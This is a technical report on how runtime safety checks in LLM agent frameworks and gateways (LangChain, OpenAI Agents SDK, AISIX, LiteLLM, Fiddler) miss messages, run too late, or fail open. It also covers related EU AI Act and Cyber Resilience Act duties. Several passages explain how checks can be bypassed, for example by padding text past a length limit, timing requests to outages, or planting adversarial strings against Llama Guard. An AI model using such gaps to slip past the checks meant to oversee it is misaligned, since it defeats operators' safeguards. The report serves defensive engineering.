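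A framework is probably not an AI system, since it produces no answers until someone connects a model. It fits better among the "tools, services, processes, or components" in Article 25(4), which deals with suppliers to high-risk systems. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers who publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, confirms that the exemption covers only open-source suppliers.

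A company building a high-risk application on LangChain could demand a written agreement from the model's supplier, but not from LangChain for its open library. This exemption for open tools would not cover LangSmith, LangChain's closed tracing platform. *Recital 89*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, encourages developers of open tools to publish documentation but does not oblige them to. The company building the application would have to learn how LangChain's hooks behave from any published documentation, the code and its own tests.

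These duties do not apply yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the high-risk rules, including Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, but the EU postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if someone significantly changes their design. Removing an important safety check could count as such a change.

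From 2 December 2026, the same regulation prohibits supplying systems without reasonable and adequate safeguards if they foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Recital 12 lists runtime guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Another consideration in the recital is whether users could foreseeably get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". A checker that anyone can disable with one argument might therefore be inadequate by itself, although the recital also takes open-source release into account in describing what a provider must do about reported misuse. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines for prohibited practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

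### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report some events since 11 September 2026. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists these as vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, gives the deadline as 24 hours. The reporting duty also covers products sold before these dates, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes, manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems.

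The Cyber Resilience Act has a separate category for open-source stewards, which are foundations, non-profits or companies that support open-source projects without directly commercialising them, according to Rybczynska's *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, as published by Springlex, requires stewards to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to the extent that they take part in development. Stewards must cooperate with market authorities but do not have all the duties of a manufacturer, according to the *Stewards playbook* from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. Purely non-commercial projects are outside the law, according to *Open source and the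 CRA*, a guide from the compliance vendor CRA Experts.

LangChain gives its library away and sells related products, so it might be either the library's manufacturer or its steward. Rybczynska notes that many questions about the steward's role remain open. In either case, the law covers product flaws that attackers can exploit. A framework bug that silently disabled safety checks could be such a flaw, but a customer's decision to delete a check from its own application is not a flaw in the framework.

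### If the shop deletes a check

Suppose the shop removes the guard model from its assistant. The AI Act did not require the guard model, because customer support for a shop is not a high-risk use. Under the amended Act, systems used only for user assistance or convenience are also not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so the duties change if the system does that instead.

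| Party | Customer support | Ranking job applicants, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop that built the system | Must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI | Must meet all high-risk requirements, with or without the check |
| Shop that bought the system | Owes nothing new because of the deletion | Becomes the provider if the deletion is a "substantial modification" |
| Vendor that sold the system | Must build in the notice that customers are dealing with AI | Must help the shop if the shop becomes the provider |
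| Authors of the open framework | Owe the shop nothing under the AI Act | Need no written agreement |
| Supplier of the general-purpose model | Keeps its existing duties for the model | Needs a written agreement with the system's provider |

The notice to customers has been required since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. If the shop had used a component to add the notice to each conversation, deleting that component could break the law, even though deleting the guard model would not.

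The shop's responsibility for a change to the applicant-ranking system depends largely on whether the change is a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or that alters the system's intended purpose. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so removing a human-approval step from a purchased system would probably qualify, while removing a banned-word filter might not. If the change qualifies, the shop takes over the provider's duties, and the vendor must give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A shop that turned its support assistant into an applicant-ranking system would become the provider by changing its purpose alone. In that case, the vendor owes no such help if it had clearly specified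 that nobody should convert the assistant to a high-risk use.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor that sells the assistant as a software product is probably a manufacturer, but the shop probably is not, because it does not sell software. If the vendor removed a filter from that product and attackers exploited the gap, the vendor might have to report the vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it.

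Other laws may matter more to the shop than the AI Act, which leaves EU data-protection law in force. If the shop deletes the redaction check and customers' card numbers start reaching the model provider, the shop needs a lawful basis for sending them. The AI Act also excludes most development and testing before a system goes into service, so a developer may switch off every check on a test machine without breaching the Act. That exclusion does not cover tests with real customers.

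## Traffic that an installed check misses or sees too late

Even if the shop deletes nothing and all four of its checks work as documented, some text can still go unchecked, because each check scans only certain messages, often fewer than its name suggests. A check can also scan the right text too late, after the application has sent the email or the customer has read the answer.

### What LangChain's redaction reads by default

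By default, LangChain's redaction middleware checks only user messages, not tool results or the model's answers. The JavaScript version has the same defaults.

The shop's middleware replaces a card number that a customer types before the message goes to the model provider. It doesn't read tool results, so when the order-lookup tool returns a card number from the shop's database, the provider receives it unchanged. The model may then repeat the number in its answer, which the middleware doesn't read either. The shop may have installed redaction to keep card numbers from its provider, but its records could easily contain more of them than its customers type.

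If the shop sets `apply_to_tool_results=True`, the middleware checks tool results before the next model call, as LangChain's *before_model* describes. But if the shop also redacts email addresses, the model receives a marker in place of the customer's address and cannot fill in the recipient of the confirmation email. The shop could avoid this by having the email tool look up the address from the order number. Side effects like this may be one reason for the narrow defaults.

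Each redaction entry also covers only one type of data. The built-in types are email addresses, card numbers, web addresses and two kinds of network address. They don't include names, phone numbers or postal addresses, so a shop that delivers parcels would have to supply its own detectors for most of its customer data. LangChain's example of layered protection, which the shop's list follows, has two redaction entries, both for email addresses. A developer who copied it unchanged would leave card numbers unprotected.

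### Which messages a filter reads

LangChain's sample input filter reads only a conversation's first message. Besides missing banned words in later messages, this appears to cause two problems when a customer resumes a stored conversation. If the first message contained a banned word, the filter finds it again on every later turn and refuses each new message, however harmless. If the first stored message is not from the customer, the filter returns without checking anything. In a shop whose chat window always opens with a greeting from the assistant, the filter would therefore never block a message. These conclusions come from reading the code rather than running it, but the code is short and leaves little room for another interpretation.

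The obvious correction is to read every message, but then one old message that matches a rule can keep blocking the resent conversation long after the model has answered it. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes this problem under the default setting, `all`. The alternative setting, `latest_turn`, makes the filter read only what came after the assistant's last message, including new tool results.

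The table compares the three approaches in a two-turn conversation where the application stores a blocked message together with the refusal.

| What the filter reads | Banned word only in turn 2 | Banned word only in turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First message (LangChain's sample) | lets turn 2 through | blocks both turns |
| Whole conversation (AISIX default) | blocks turn 2 | blocks both turns |
| Latest turn (AISIX option) | blocks turn 2 | blocks turn 1 only |

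Reading only the latest turn suits a word filter best. It is a poor way to redact, because AISIX still sends the older messages to the model with any card numbers in them unredacted.

LangChain's sample guard model, by contrast, reads only the last message. It receives the assistant's answer without the customer's question, so it has to judge a reply such as "Yes, that is safe to mix" without being told what the customer wants to mix. It also skips anything the assistant wrote earlier in the run, such as a remark that accompanied a tool call.

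### Handoffs and tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, developers attach checks to individual agents and tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks run only on the function tools they are attached to.

Suppose the shop has a triage agent that can answer simple questions or hand the customer to a refund agent. Every conversation starts with the triage agent, and each agent has one input check and one output check.

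| Check | Triage agent answers | Triage agent hands off to refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent's input check | runs | runs |
| Triage agent's output check | does not run after a handoff, so runs here | does not run |
| Refund agent's input check | does not run | does not run |
| Refund agent's output check | does not run | runs |

The refund agent's input check never runs in this arrangement. A developer might well have put the strictest check there, since that agent can spend the shop's money. If the application started the customer's next turn with the refund agent, that agent's input check would run and the triage agent's would not.

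OpenAI says it attaches checks to agents because different agents need different checks, and because keeping each check with its agent makes the code easier to read. This design is reasonable, but it makes it easy to assume that a check protects its agent wherever the agent appears in a workflow.

Tool checks run on every call to the function they are attached to, whichever agent makes the call, but they cover only functions that the developer has defined as tools. OpenAI excludes handoffs, the tools it hosts (such as web search, file search and its code interpreter) and built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or edit files. A developer who turns an agent into a tool for another agent cannot attach tool checks to it directly. These exclusions may change between versions. In August 2026, the security vendor Arcjet reported that, according to OpenAI's guide, developers could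 now also attach checks to tools from local servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

The exclusion of shell commands matters because they are among the riskiest things an agent can run. OpenAI recommends human approval for them instead. Approval also covers more cases than the agent-level checks, because it can pause a run when the tool belongs to an agent that took over in a handoff, or to one that another agent calls as a tool. For automatic checks in a workflow with several agents, OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". In the shop's case, that would mean attaching the check to the refund function.

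Sample code can cause a more basic mistake. Both of OpenAI's guides introduce input checks with an example meant to stop customers from getting help with math homework. In *Guardrails and human review*, the check triggers when the message is homework. In one example in the JavaScript guide, it triggers when the message is *not* homework, so it would stop ordinary customers and let homework through. Someone would notice this quickly in a shop, but an inverted check for something rare might be harder to spot if the application treated its result only as a warning.

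### Routes and replies that gateways skip

These problems can remain even when every model call goes through a gateway, because gateways read only some kinds of traffic and forward the rest untouched. The exceptions are easy to miss in a long manual.

The AISIX gateway runs no checks on its file routes, whatever the administrator has configured, so a customer's upload can reach the provider with text that the gateway would block in a chat message. The usage records don't show that checks were skipped, because the fields for check results stay empty. AISIX advises administrators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

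AISIX also does not check the reasoning that some models write before their answer. According to the documentation, it used to scan this text on some routes but has stopped, so a banned term that appears only in the reasoning no longer blocks the response. This matters mainly for applications that display the reasoning, because their customers would see unchecked text.

Tool calls are the most important exception for an agent. LangWatch's *Guardrails* explains that the gateway skips its check on the response when the model returns a tool call, because there is no assistant text to evaluate. It suggests checking the arguments in the next request, or using a dedicated check. The first option would be too late for the shop's email, because the application normally sends the arguments back to the gateway with the tool's result, after the customer has received the email.

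A check can also miss some requests to a model without anyone changing the check, because coverage depends on the name that the request uses. AISIX administrators can attach a check to one model and then put that model in a group, perhaps so that requests can go to another model when it is busy. A request to the group does not run its members' checks, even if the gateway sends it to the model that has the check. Similarly, a check on `openai/*` covers every model name that the wildcard serves, but if someone later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that model use the new entry and skip the check.

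A gateway can detect a problem in a request and still forward it unchanged. On AISIX's pass-through routes, which forward requests in the provider's own format, the built-in check for personal data cannot write its changes back into the request. If the check is set only to mask the data, the provider receives the original. An administrator who needs to keep card numbers from the provider on these routes has to choose blocking instead. AISIX also has a monitor mode, which is useful for measuring false alarms before turning on blocking. It records what a check would have done but lets everything through until someone turns blocking on.

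### Checks that run alongside the agent

OpenAI's replacement client runs input checks alongside a single model call, but the Agents SDK by default runs them alongside the whole agent, including its tools. If a check finds a violation, the SDK stops the run, but the agent may already have called a tool.

With invented but plausible times, the two modes look like this:

```
parallel (default)
  check    0.0 s ------------------------> 1.5 s  violation found
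  agent    0.0 s --model call--> 0.9 s --email tool--> 1.1 s

blocking
  check    0.0 s ------------------------> 1.5 s  violation found
  agent    never starts
```

In the first case, the email goes out 0.4 seconds before the SDK raises an error at 1.5 seconds. The shop's log still shows a check that found a violation and stopped the agent.

If a check takes 1.5 seconds and the agent takes 6, running them in parallel means the customer waits 6 seconds instead of 7.5 when a message passes. The time saved is at most the duration of the check, so it is small for a fast classifier and larger for a slow guard model. However, a slow guard model also gives the agent more time to call a tool before the check finishes.

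Soon after the SDK's release in March 2025, the GitHub user rach (2025) proposed making the agent wait for its input checks. A maintainer, rm-openai, closed the proposal on 1 April and suggested running the check in ordinary Python code before starting the agent. When rach asked why the agent started first, the maintainer said this was to reduce latency, because the agent would already have made progress by the time the check passed.

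A later proposal added a parameter, `run_in_parallel`, that makes the agent wait when set to `False`. Parallel execution remains the default. RVV-karma, who wrote the parameter's documentation, says that waiting lowers cost and prevents race conditions (results that depend on which of two operations finishes first). RVV-karma held the documentation back until the feature was released in version 0.5.x. According to OpenAI's release history (2026), version 0.5.0 came out on 5 November 2025, about seven months after the first proposal was closed.

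The maintainer's argument works for most traffic, because most messages pass, but the damage occurs in the few that do not. When an agent can only look things up, a late check does little harm beyond the cost of the model call and the exposure of the message to the provider. For an agent that sends emails or issues refunds, the shop should either make the agent wait for the input check or put an approval or a tool check on those functions. The second option lets the input check keep running in parallel, because the approval or tool check still has to finish before the function runs.

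Redaction has to finish before the model call, and it should not run in parallel with other input checks either. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that input checks that change the text can produce wrong results when run in parallel, and recommends running them in sequence. For instance, a guard model running alongside a redaction check might read either the card number or the marker that replaces it, depending on which check finished first.

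Output checks in the Agents SDK have no parallel setting because they always run after the agent has finished. They can stop an answer, but by then every tool call in the run has finished. The shop's LangChain filter doesn't run in parallel with the model, since a `before_agent` hook finishes before the first model call.

### Text that the customer has already received

Streaming creates a similar problem for answers. Without it, the application has the complete answer before the customer receives any of it, so a check can replace a bad answer. With streaming, a check may find a card number in the fortieth piece after all forty have reached the customer's device. The shop's web page can hide the text, but the customer may have read or copied it, and a program that received the stream may have stored it.

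OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that prohibited content may appear briefly before a check triggers if a developer turns on streaming in the company's replacement client, because the output checks then run while the text is going out. Streaming is off by default, and with it off, all checks finish before the application shows the answer.

Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the Agents SDK's checks "no longer block anything" when streaming is enabled. It reports that OpenAI closed the library's GitHub issue about this problem, number 300, as not planned. Theory Delta read the code of version 0.11.1 but did not run it, and rates its confidence as medium.

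The claim is right about output checks, which start only after the agent has finished and the text has gone out. It is too broad for input and tool checks. By March 2026, when Theory Delta published, developers could already make the agent wait for input checks to finish before it started, so no text could stream before then. Tool checks also still run before their functions. Theory Delta itself suggests filtering the text between the SDK and the customer's screen, which would restore some control over the output.

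The shop's guard model runs at `after_agent`, so in a streamed conversation it checks an answer only after the customer has received it. OpenAI's output checks have the same limitation. The guard model can still replace the stored copy, which keeps the text out of the next model call.

### Holding back the last 128 characters

An application can redact streamed text if it delays the text slightly before sending it. LangChain added this delay to its redaction middleware in version 1.3.2, and it applies when developers set `apply_to_output=True`. In earlier versions, the same setting redacts the message only after the model has finished it, when a streaming application has already sent the original.

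Checking each piece separately would not be enough. Suppose the model writes LangChain's sample card number and the provider delivers it in two pieces:

```
piece 1:   ... refunded to card 5105-1051-
piece 2:   0510-5100 within five days.
```

When a sixteen-digit card number is split into two eight-digit pieces, a detector that checks each piece separately does not find it, but the customer sees the full number on screen.

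The newer middleware holds back the last 128 characters of the text. If the answer is 200 characters long when piece 1 has arrived, the application has sent the first 72 characters and is holding the other 128, which include the first half of the card number. When piece 2 arrives, the detector checks the held text and the new piece together, 155 characters, finds the whole number and replaces it with a marker. The application then sends the beginning of this text, holds back the end again, and releases the remainder when the model finishes.

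The delay is small. In English, 128 characters is about twenty words, so a long answer still appears gradually, while a very short one arrives all at once. The same procedure covers tool-call arguments and tool results when the application streams them to a screen. LangChain describes it as redacting what goes out over the stream, so the email tool itself may still receive the unredacted arguments.

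The method fails for matches longer than 128 characters, because the application may send the beginning of a match before the end arrives. Card numbers and email addresses are well under this limit, but a long access token may exceed it. LangChain advises developers who write their own detectors to keep matches within the limit.

The developers seem to have needed several attempts to get the details right. CodSpeed, a performance-testing service, lists commits from the feature's development. Judging by their titles, one commit removed a rule for releasing text at spaces. Such a rule would be risky for card numbers, which people often write with a space after every fourth digit. Another extended the redaction to an older format for streamed messages, presumably still used by applications that had not moved to the newer interface.

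Netresearch maintains a language-model extension for the TYPO3 website system. Its *ADR-088* (2026) describes a similar design that holds back 128 bytes, and another way redaction can fail. If the software replaces the first part of a secret key with `sk-***` and then adds the next piece to that marker, the result no longer matches the pattern for keys, which does not allow asterisks, so the rest of the key would go out unredacted. Netresearch therefore keeps the original text and searches it again each time a piece arrives. Its first version also sent everything after the first 50 kilobytes unredacted, which Netresearch corrected the next day.

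### Longer buffers for guard models

Twenty words are enough to recognise a card number, but a guard model that judges meaning needs more. NeMo Guardrails holds back larger chunks, by default 200 tokens (pieces of words, about 150 English words in total), and also checks the preceding 50 tokens to catch violations that cross the boundary, according to tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026). Smaller chunks reach the customer sooner but give the check less text to judge and require more calls. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking sentence by sentence, so that chunks end at natural boundaries and the application releases only checked text.

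A chunked check can still be too late for an answer that is harmful only as a whole. If the first four steps of a set of instructions look innocent and the fifth reveals their purpose, the customer already has the first four. For some kinds of check, AISIX avoids this by holding the complete answer until it has been checked. By default it holds at most 262,144 bytes, far more than a normal support answer, and blocks anything longer. Holding an answer removes the benefit of streaming it, so a shop that holds every answer might as well turn streaming off.

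### Systems that only report a violation afterwards

Some products check an answer only after sending all of it. Portkey's gateway runs its output check when the stream has finished and sends the result as one extra chunk. The application can then retry, show a warning or do nothing. The check always runs, but the stream includes its result only if the developer has turned off strict compatibility with OpenAI's format.

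LangWatch's ordinary response check also only flags a streamed answer. LangWatch offers a separate check that runs on each piece with visible text and can stop the stream at that point. If a result takes longer than 50 milliseconds, the piece is sent unchecked, so this check suits fast pattern matching much better than a guard model. In Drupal, another website system, the AI module's checks work only on complete output, when the user already has the streamed text, according to *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*.

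Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) shows how such an arrangement can arise. Its checks ran in a part of the software that streamed answers could not pass through, so for a time nothing examined those answers. Netresearch first added a check of up to 50,000 bytes at the end of each stream, which it calls an audit rather than enforcement. It later added the redaction described above, which covers only secrets that the software can mask. When a whole answer is unacceptable under a rule, the software can still only record the violation. Netresearch says that blocking the answer requires turning streaming off.

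From an audit of this kind, the shop can learn that a customer received another person's address, which it may have to act on, and how often the model breaks a rule. But the audit comes too late to protect the person whose address was disclosed.

### The support agent, path by path

The table shows how these limits affect the shop's assistant. In this example, the assistant uses LangChain's sample filter and guard model, redacts card numbers with the default settings, and requires human approval for emails. The shop stores conversations, which begin with the customer's message, and streams the model's text to the customer.

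| Path | Checks the shop expects | What actually runs |
|---|---|---|
| First message in a conversation | Input filter, redaction | Both |
| Later messages in the same conversation | Input filter, redaction | Redaction; the filter rereads the first message |
| Help pages from the retriever | Redaction | None |
| Result of the order lookup | Redaction | None |
| Remarks the model writes alongside a tool call | Redaction, guard model | None |
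| Email to the customer | Redaction, human approval, guard model | Human approval |
| Final answer | Redaction, guard model | Guard model, after the customer has received the text |

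## What happens when a safety check cannot run

A safety check can receive the right text at the right time and still fail to return a result. This rarely happens with the shop's word filter and redaction, which are ordinary code inside the application. But the guard model runs on another server, which the application has to call for every answer, and that call can fail in several ways.

| Problem | What the application receives | When it ends |
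|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing within the time allowed | Usually when traffic falls |
| Network error | A refused or broken connection | When the network or server recovers |
| Rate limit | HTTP status 429, "too many requests" | Usually when traffic falls |
| Expired key | HTTP status 401, "unauthorized" | When someone renews the key |
| Wrong model name | An error from the provider | When someone corrects the name |
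| Unreadable verdict | A reply that the code does not recognise | Varies; it may affect one answer or all of them |

When a safety check cannot run, an application can fail open, which lets the request through unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. The choice depends partly on how long the problem lasts. Failing open during a short network error leaves a few requests unchecked, but failing open with an expired key leaves every request unchecked until somebody notices.

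### How ordinary error handling makes the choice

A programmer who wants the assistant to survive small problems might write this:

```
try:
    verdict = guard_model(answer)
on error:
    log("guard model failed")
    verdict = "SAFE"
```

This code fails open. Another programmer, who prefers to return a refusal on any error, would write code that fails closed. Both are normal ways to handle errors, and a programmer can choose either without thinking about safety.

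tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* claims that almost no team can say which mode its system uses. The post gives no data for this, but it describes a plausible outage. A safety classifier times out, a general error handler turns the timeout into a refusal, and every request fails for forty minutes while the main model works normally.

LangChain's sample code has no error handling around the call to its guard model. If the call fails, the error ends the run, so the sample fails closed. This gives the shop limited protection, because the guard model runs only after the email has been sent.

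### OpenAI Guardrails continues by default

OpenAI Guardrails, the replacement client described earlier, fails open by default. If a check fails to run, the library reports `tripwire_triggered=False`, as it would for a harmless message, and continues. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure.

In OpenAI's *Runtime* source code, the library runs each check inside a block that catches any exception. If a check raises one, the library logs the error and creates a result containing `execution_failed=True` and the original exception. An application can detect this failure only if its developer wrote code to look for it. OpenAI's introductory sample handles only the exception for a detected violation, so an application copied from it would miss the failure.

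The library validates each check's settings when it creates the check, and stops with an error if they are invalid. Because a misspelt model name is still text, it probably passes this validation and then fails on every request, which makes it an especially bad case. The shop's settings file would list a check that never produces a verdict, and the only signs would be log entries and a field that nobody reads.

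With the strict setting, `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the library raises an exception when a check fails to execute, and the application has to handle that exception separately from a violation. Developers pass the setting when they create the client, so an auditor can't tell which mode is on from the JSON file of checks alone. An application with several clients needs the setting on each one.

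OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe" and the strict mode "Fail-Secure". The name "Fail-Safe" may mislead, since engineers often use it for a system that ends up in a harmless state when it fails, such as a train whose brakes engage when it loses air pressure.

The default was the same in OpenAI's documentation of November 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI's TypeScript version shares it. In March 2026 the Python package was at version 0.2.1 and OpenAI still labelled it a preview. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library from the security company that used the same parameter and default in May. These sources do not confirm OpenAI's default for late 2026. A developer can avoid relying on the default by setting the parameter to `True` explicitly.

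### LiteLLM and the services behind it

LiteLLM's gateway lets a company connect its own checking service through a general interface. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes two settings for failures, and both fail closed by default. `unreachable_fallback` covers network errors, timeouts and the HTTP statuses 502, 503 and 504, which usually mean a server is down or overloaded. `fail_on_error` covers any error.

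| Problem | Both defaults | `unreachable_fallback: fail_open` | `fail_on_error: false` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, network error or status 503 | blocks | lets through | lets through |
| Expired key (status 401) | blocks | blocks | lets through |
| Reply that LiteLLM cannot parse | blocks | blocks | lets through |
| Valid reply that says to block | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The middle setting suits an administrator who wants to tolerate short outages but not run for weeks with an expired key. LiteLLM calls `fail_on_error: false` "a complete bypass on failure" and advises against it where the check is a hard security boundary. Either setting works only in a version that supports it.

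These defaults apply to the general interface, and services with their own LiteLLM connector can have different ones. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a check from the AI security company Gray Swan, which waits up to 30 seconds for a reply and then fails open by default. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, which covers a Palo Alto Networks service, and *Vigil Guard* describe checks that fail closed by default, as do its pages on the PromptGuard and XecGuard connectors. An administrator who adds Gray Swan's check to a gateway where every other check fails closed would have to set `fail_open: false` to make it fail closed too.

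"Fail open" covers different errors in different products. Prisma AIRS and NeuralTrust's plug-in both fail closed by default, but an administrator can set either to fail open. Prisma AIRS then lets requests through after timeouts, rate limits and server errors, but still blocks them if the key has expired or the security profile is wrong. NeuralTrust's plug-in lets requests through on every HTTP status except 200, including the 401 for an expired key. The Prisma AIRS approach seems better, because waiting will not fix a bad key and blocking makes someone look for the cause.

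A safety service can also appear to work when its detector has failed. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a check for personal data and secrets that connects through LiteLLM's general interface. If Fiddler's server does not respond, LiteLLM blocks the request. But if the server responds and its detector has crashed or timed out, Fiddler by default returns status 200 and the action `NONE`, the same action it returns for clean text. LiteLLM cannot distinguish this failure from a clean result, so it forwards the request.

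```
unreachable_fallback: fail_closed    # LiteLLM: server does not answer
failure_mode: open                   # Fiddler: detector fails inside the server
```

Both lines are defaults, so they apply even if an administrator omits them. Fiddler says it keeps the second default for backward compatibility but recommends `closed` for security-sensitive uses.

With these defaults, what happens when a detector is slow depends on which timeout expires first. Fiddler stops waiting for its detectors after 12 seconds and lets the request through. LiteLLM has its own timeout, which is 5 seconds in one of its examples. With that value, LiteLLM times out first, treats the service as unreachable and blocks the request. If someone raised LiteLLM's timeout to 20 seconds to reduce failed requests, Fiddler would time out first and let unchecked text through.

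In the LangWatch gateway, checks on complete requests and responses fail closed by default, but checks on streamed pieces always fail open, whatever the administrator chooses. LangWatch considers a stalled stream worse than an occasional unchecked piece. The settings page labels the switch that controls failures "Default-block on evaluator failure", but according to the documentation, turning it on makes the check fail open.

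### Verdicts that the application cannot read

A guard model can also reply promptly with something other than a verdict. LangChain's sample asks for SAFE or UNSAFE and then applies this test:

```
if "UNSAFE" in reply:
    replace the answer with a refusal
```

The code never looks for the word SAFE, so any reply without UNSAFE in capitals lets the answer through:

| Guard model's reply | Result |
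|---|---|
| `SAFE` | answer passes |
| `UNSAFE` | refusal |
| `unsafe` | answer passes |
| `Not safe.` | answer passes |
| an empty reply | answer passes |
| `I can't help with that.` | answer passes |
| `I see nothing UNSAFE here.` | refusal |

A general-purpose model used as a guard may reply "I can't help with that", refusing to discuss the answer it is supposed to judge. This case deserves the most attention because refusal seems most likely for the worst answers, which would then reach the customer.

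The sample therefore fails closed when the call raises an error and open when the reply is unreadable. A stricter version treats both in the same way:

```
function check(answer):
    try:
        reply = guard_model(answer, timeout = 3 seconds)
    on error:
        record("guard model did not answer")
        return REFUSAL

    verdict = uppercase(remove_spaces_at_ends(reply))
    if verdict == "SAFE":
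        return answer
    if verdict != "UNSAFE":
        record("unreadable verdict", reply)
    return REFUSAL
```

Here only the exact word SAFE releases the answer. The earlier Haystack router treats unmatched replies in much the same way. This rule wrongly blocks more answers, since a guard model that writes "SAFE." with a full stop would block everything. The developer would see this in the records and could permit the full stop, or use a model interface that restricts replies to fixed values. Recording unreadable verdicts separately from real violations also prevents a formatting problem from looking like a surge in harmful answers.

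LiteLLM accepts a reply from Gray Swan's service only if it reports no error and contains a score given as a number from 0 to 1. Otherwise, LiteLLM counts the check as failed and, by default, lets the request through. A score of 0.9 sent as text instead of a number would therefore not block the request.

An earlier version of NeuralTrust's plug-in had a gap like LangChain's. Judging by its code, it blocked a request only when the reply's `status` field was `block`, so it let the request through if that field was missing, even when the administrator had chosen to fail closed. It also let the request through when the status was `ask`, meant for cases where a person should decide, because it had no way to prompt anyone.

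### The arithmetic of the two choices

Suppose the shop's assistant receives a million requests a day, spread evenly. The model is available 99.9 percent of the time and the guard model 99.5 percent. If their failures are independent, meaning that an outage of one says nothing about the other, both are available

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994005

of the time, or about 99.4 percent. For an average day this gives:

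| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 999,000 | 994,005 |
| Answered without a check | 4,995 | 0 |
| Requests without an answer | 1,000 | 5,995 |

Failing open leaves about 5,000 answers a day unchecked. Failing closed leaves none, but about six times as many customers get no answer.

To decide whether to fail closed, the shop needs to know how often the guard model rejects an answer. If it rejects one in a thousand, the 4,995 unchecked answers contain about five that it would have rejected. Failing closed stops those five but also withholds about 4,990 acceptable answers. Withholding that many is probably justified if each of the five discloses another customer's address, but it isn't if they are merely rude.

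The independence assumption is doubtful because the two models may share a provider, a network or an account, but this has a limited effect on the averages. If the main model failed only when the guard model was also down, availability under fail closed would rise to 99.5 percent, and about 4,000 answers a day would go unchecked under fail open. If the two never failed together, the figures would be 99.4 percent and 5,000.

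The timing of outages matters more. An availability of 99.5 percent allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a thirty-day month, and these hours may well come all at once. The shop would then give about 150,000 unchecked answers on one day and none on the other 29. The number could be higher, because guard models often fail when traffic is heaviest. According to tianpan.co, teams tend to give the guard model much less capacity than the main model, so it reaches its limit first.

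The estimate of five bad answers also assumes that harmful requests arrive at random. Someone who wants to get past the guard model can wait for an outage or try to cause a failure. For example, Fiddler's check reads at most 50,000 characters of a request by default. In open mode, it skips ordinary message text beyond that limit, so a user might hide harmful text behind long filler. In closed mode, it blocks the request.

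Failing closed lets anyone who can overload the guard model stop the whole assistant. tianpan.co also cites research in which strings of about 30 characters, planted in a shared prompt template for example, made Llama Guard 3 wrongly flag over 97 percent of the requests containing them. But that attack would work whether the system fails open or closed, because the guard model runs normally and returns a wrong verdict.

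### Choosing by what the application does

Failing open is reasonable where a missed violation does little harm and an interruption is very disruptive. A tianpan.co post gives the example of a coding assistant whose output filter mostly catches accidentally included secrets. Ten minutes without that filter may be acceptable. Failing open is much more serious, according to the same post, for a chat service with children among its users or a medical service whose filter enforces a legal requirement.

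A safety check should generally fail closed, meaning it blocks the action when it cannot run, if the action can't be undone. Redaction should fail closed because a card number can't be taken back once a provider has received it. Checks on refunds and emails should too. Human approval in LangChain already fails closed, so an email stays unsent until someone is available to approve it.

The final answer is harder to handle. When the guard model is down, the shop could withhold every answer, even those about opening hours and the returns policy, but it has several less drastic options.

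The framework can retry the check. If each attempt failed independently 0.5 percent of the time, one retry would reduce the failures among a million daily checks from 5,000 to 25. Dropped connections may be roughly independent, but a retry during a long outage will also fail. LiteLLM's general interface can repeat a check up to five times after a timeout or lost connection. Each attempt gets the full timeout, so with one retry and a limit of 5 seconds, a customer could wait 10 seconds for the check alone.

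If the guard model cannot run, the shop can use a simpler backup. tianpan.co suggests matching text patterns, running a smaller classifier on the shop's own machines, or reusing stored verdicts for repeated prompts. The backup should not depend on the same provider as the guard model, or one outage will disable both. Text patterns would still find card numbers and known phrases in the 5,000 answers, but they would miss most violations that depend on meaning.

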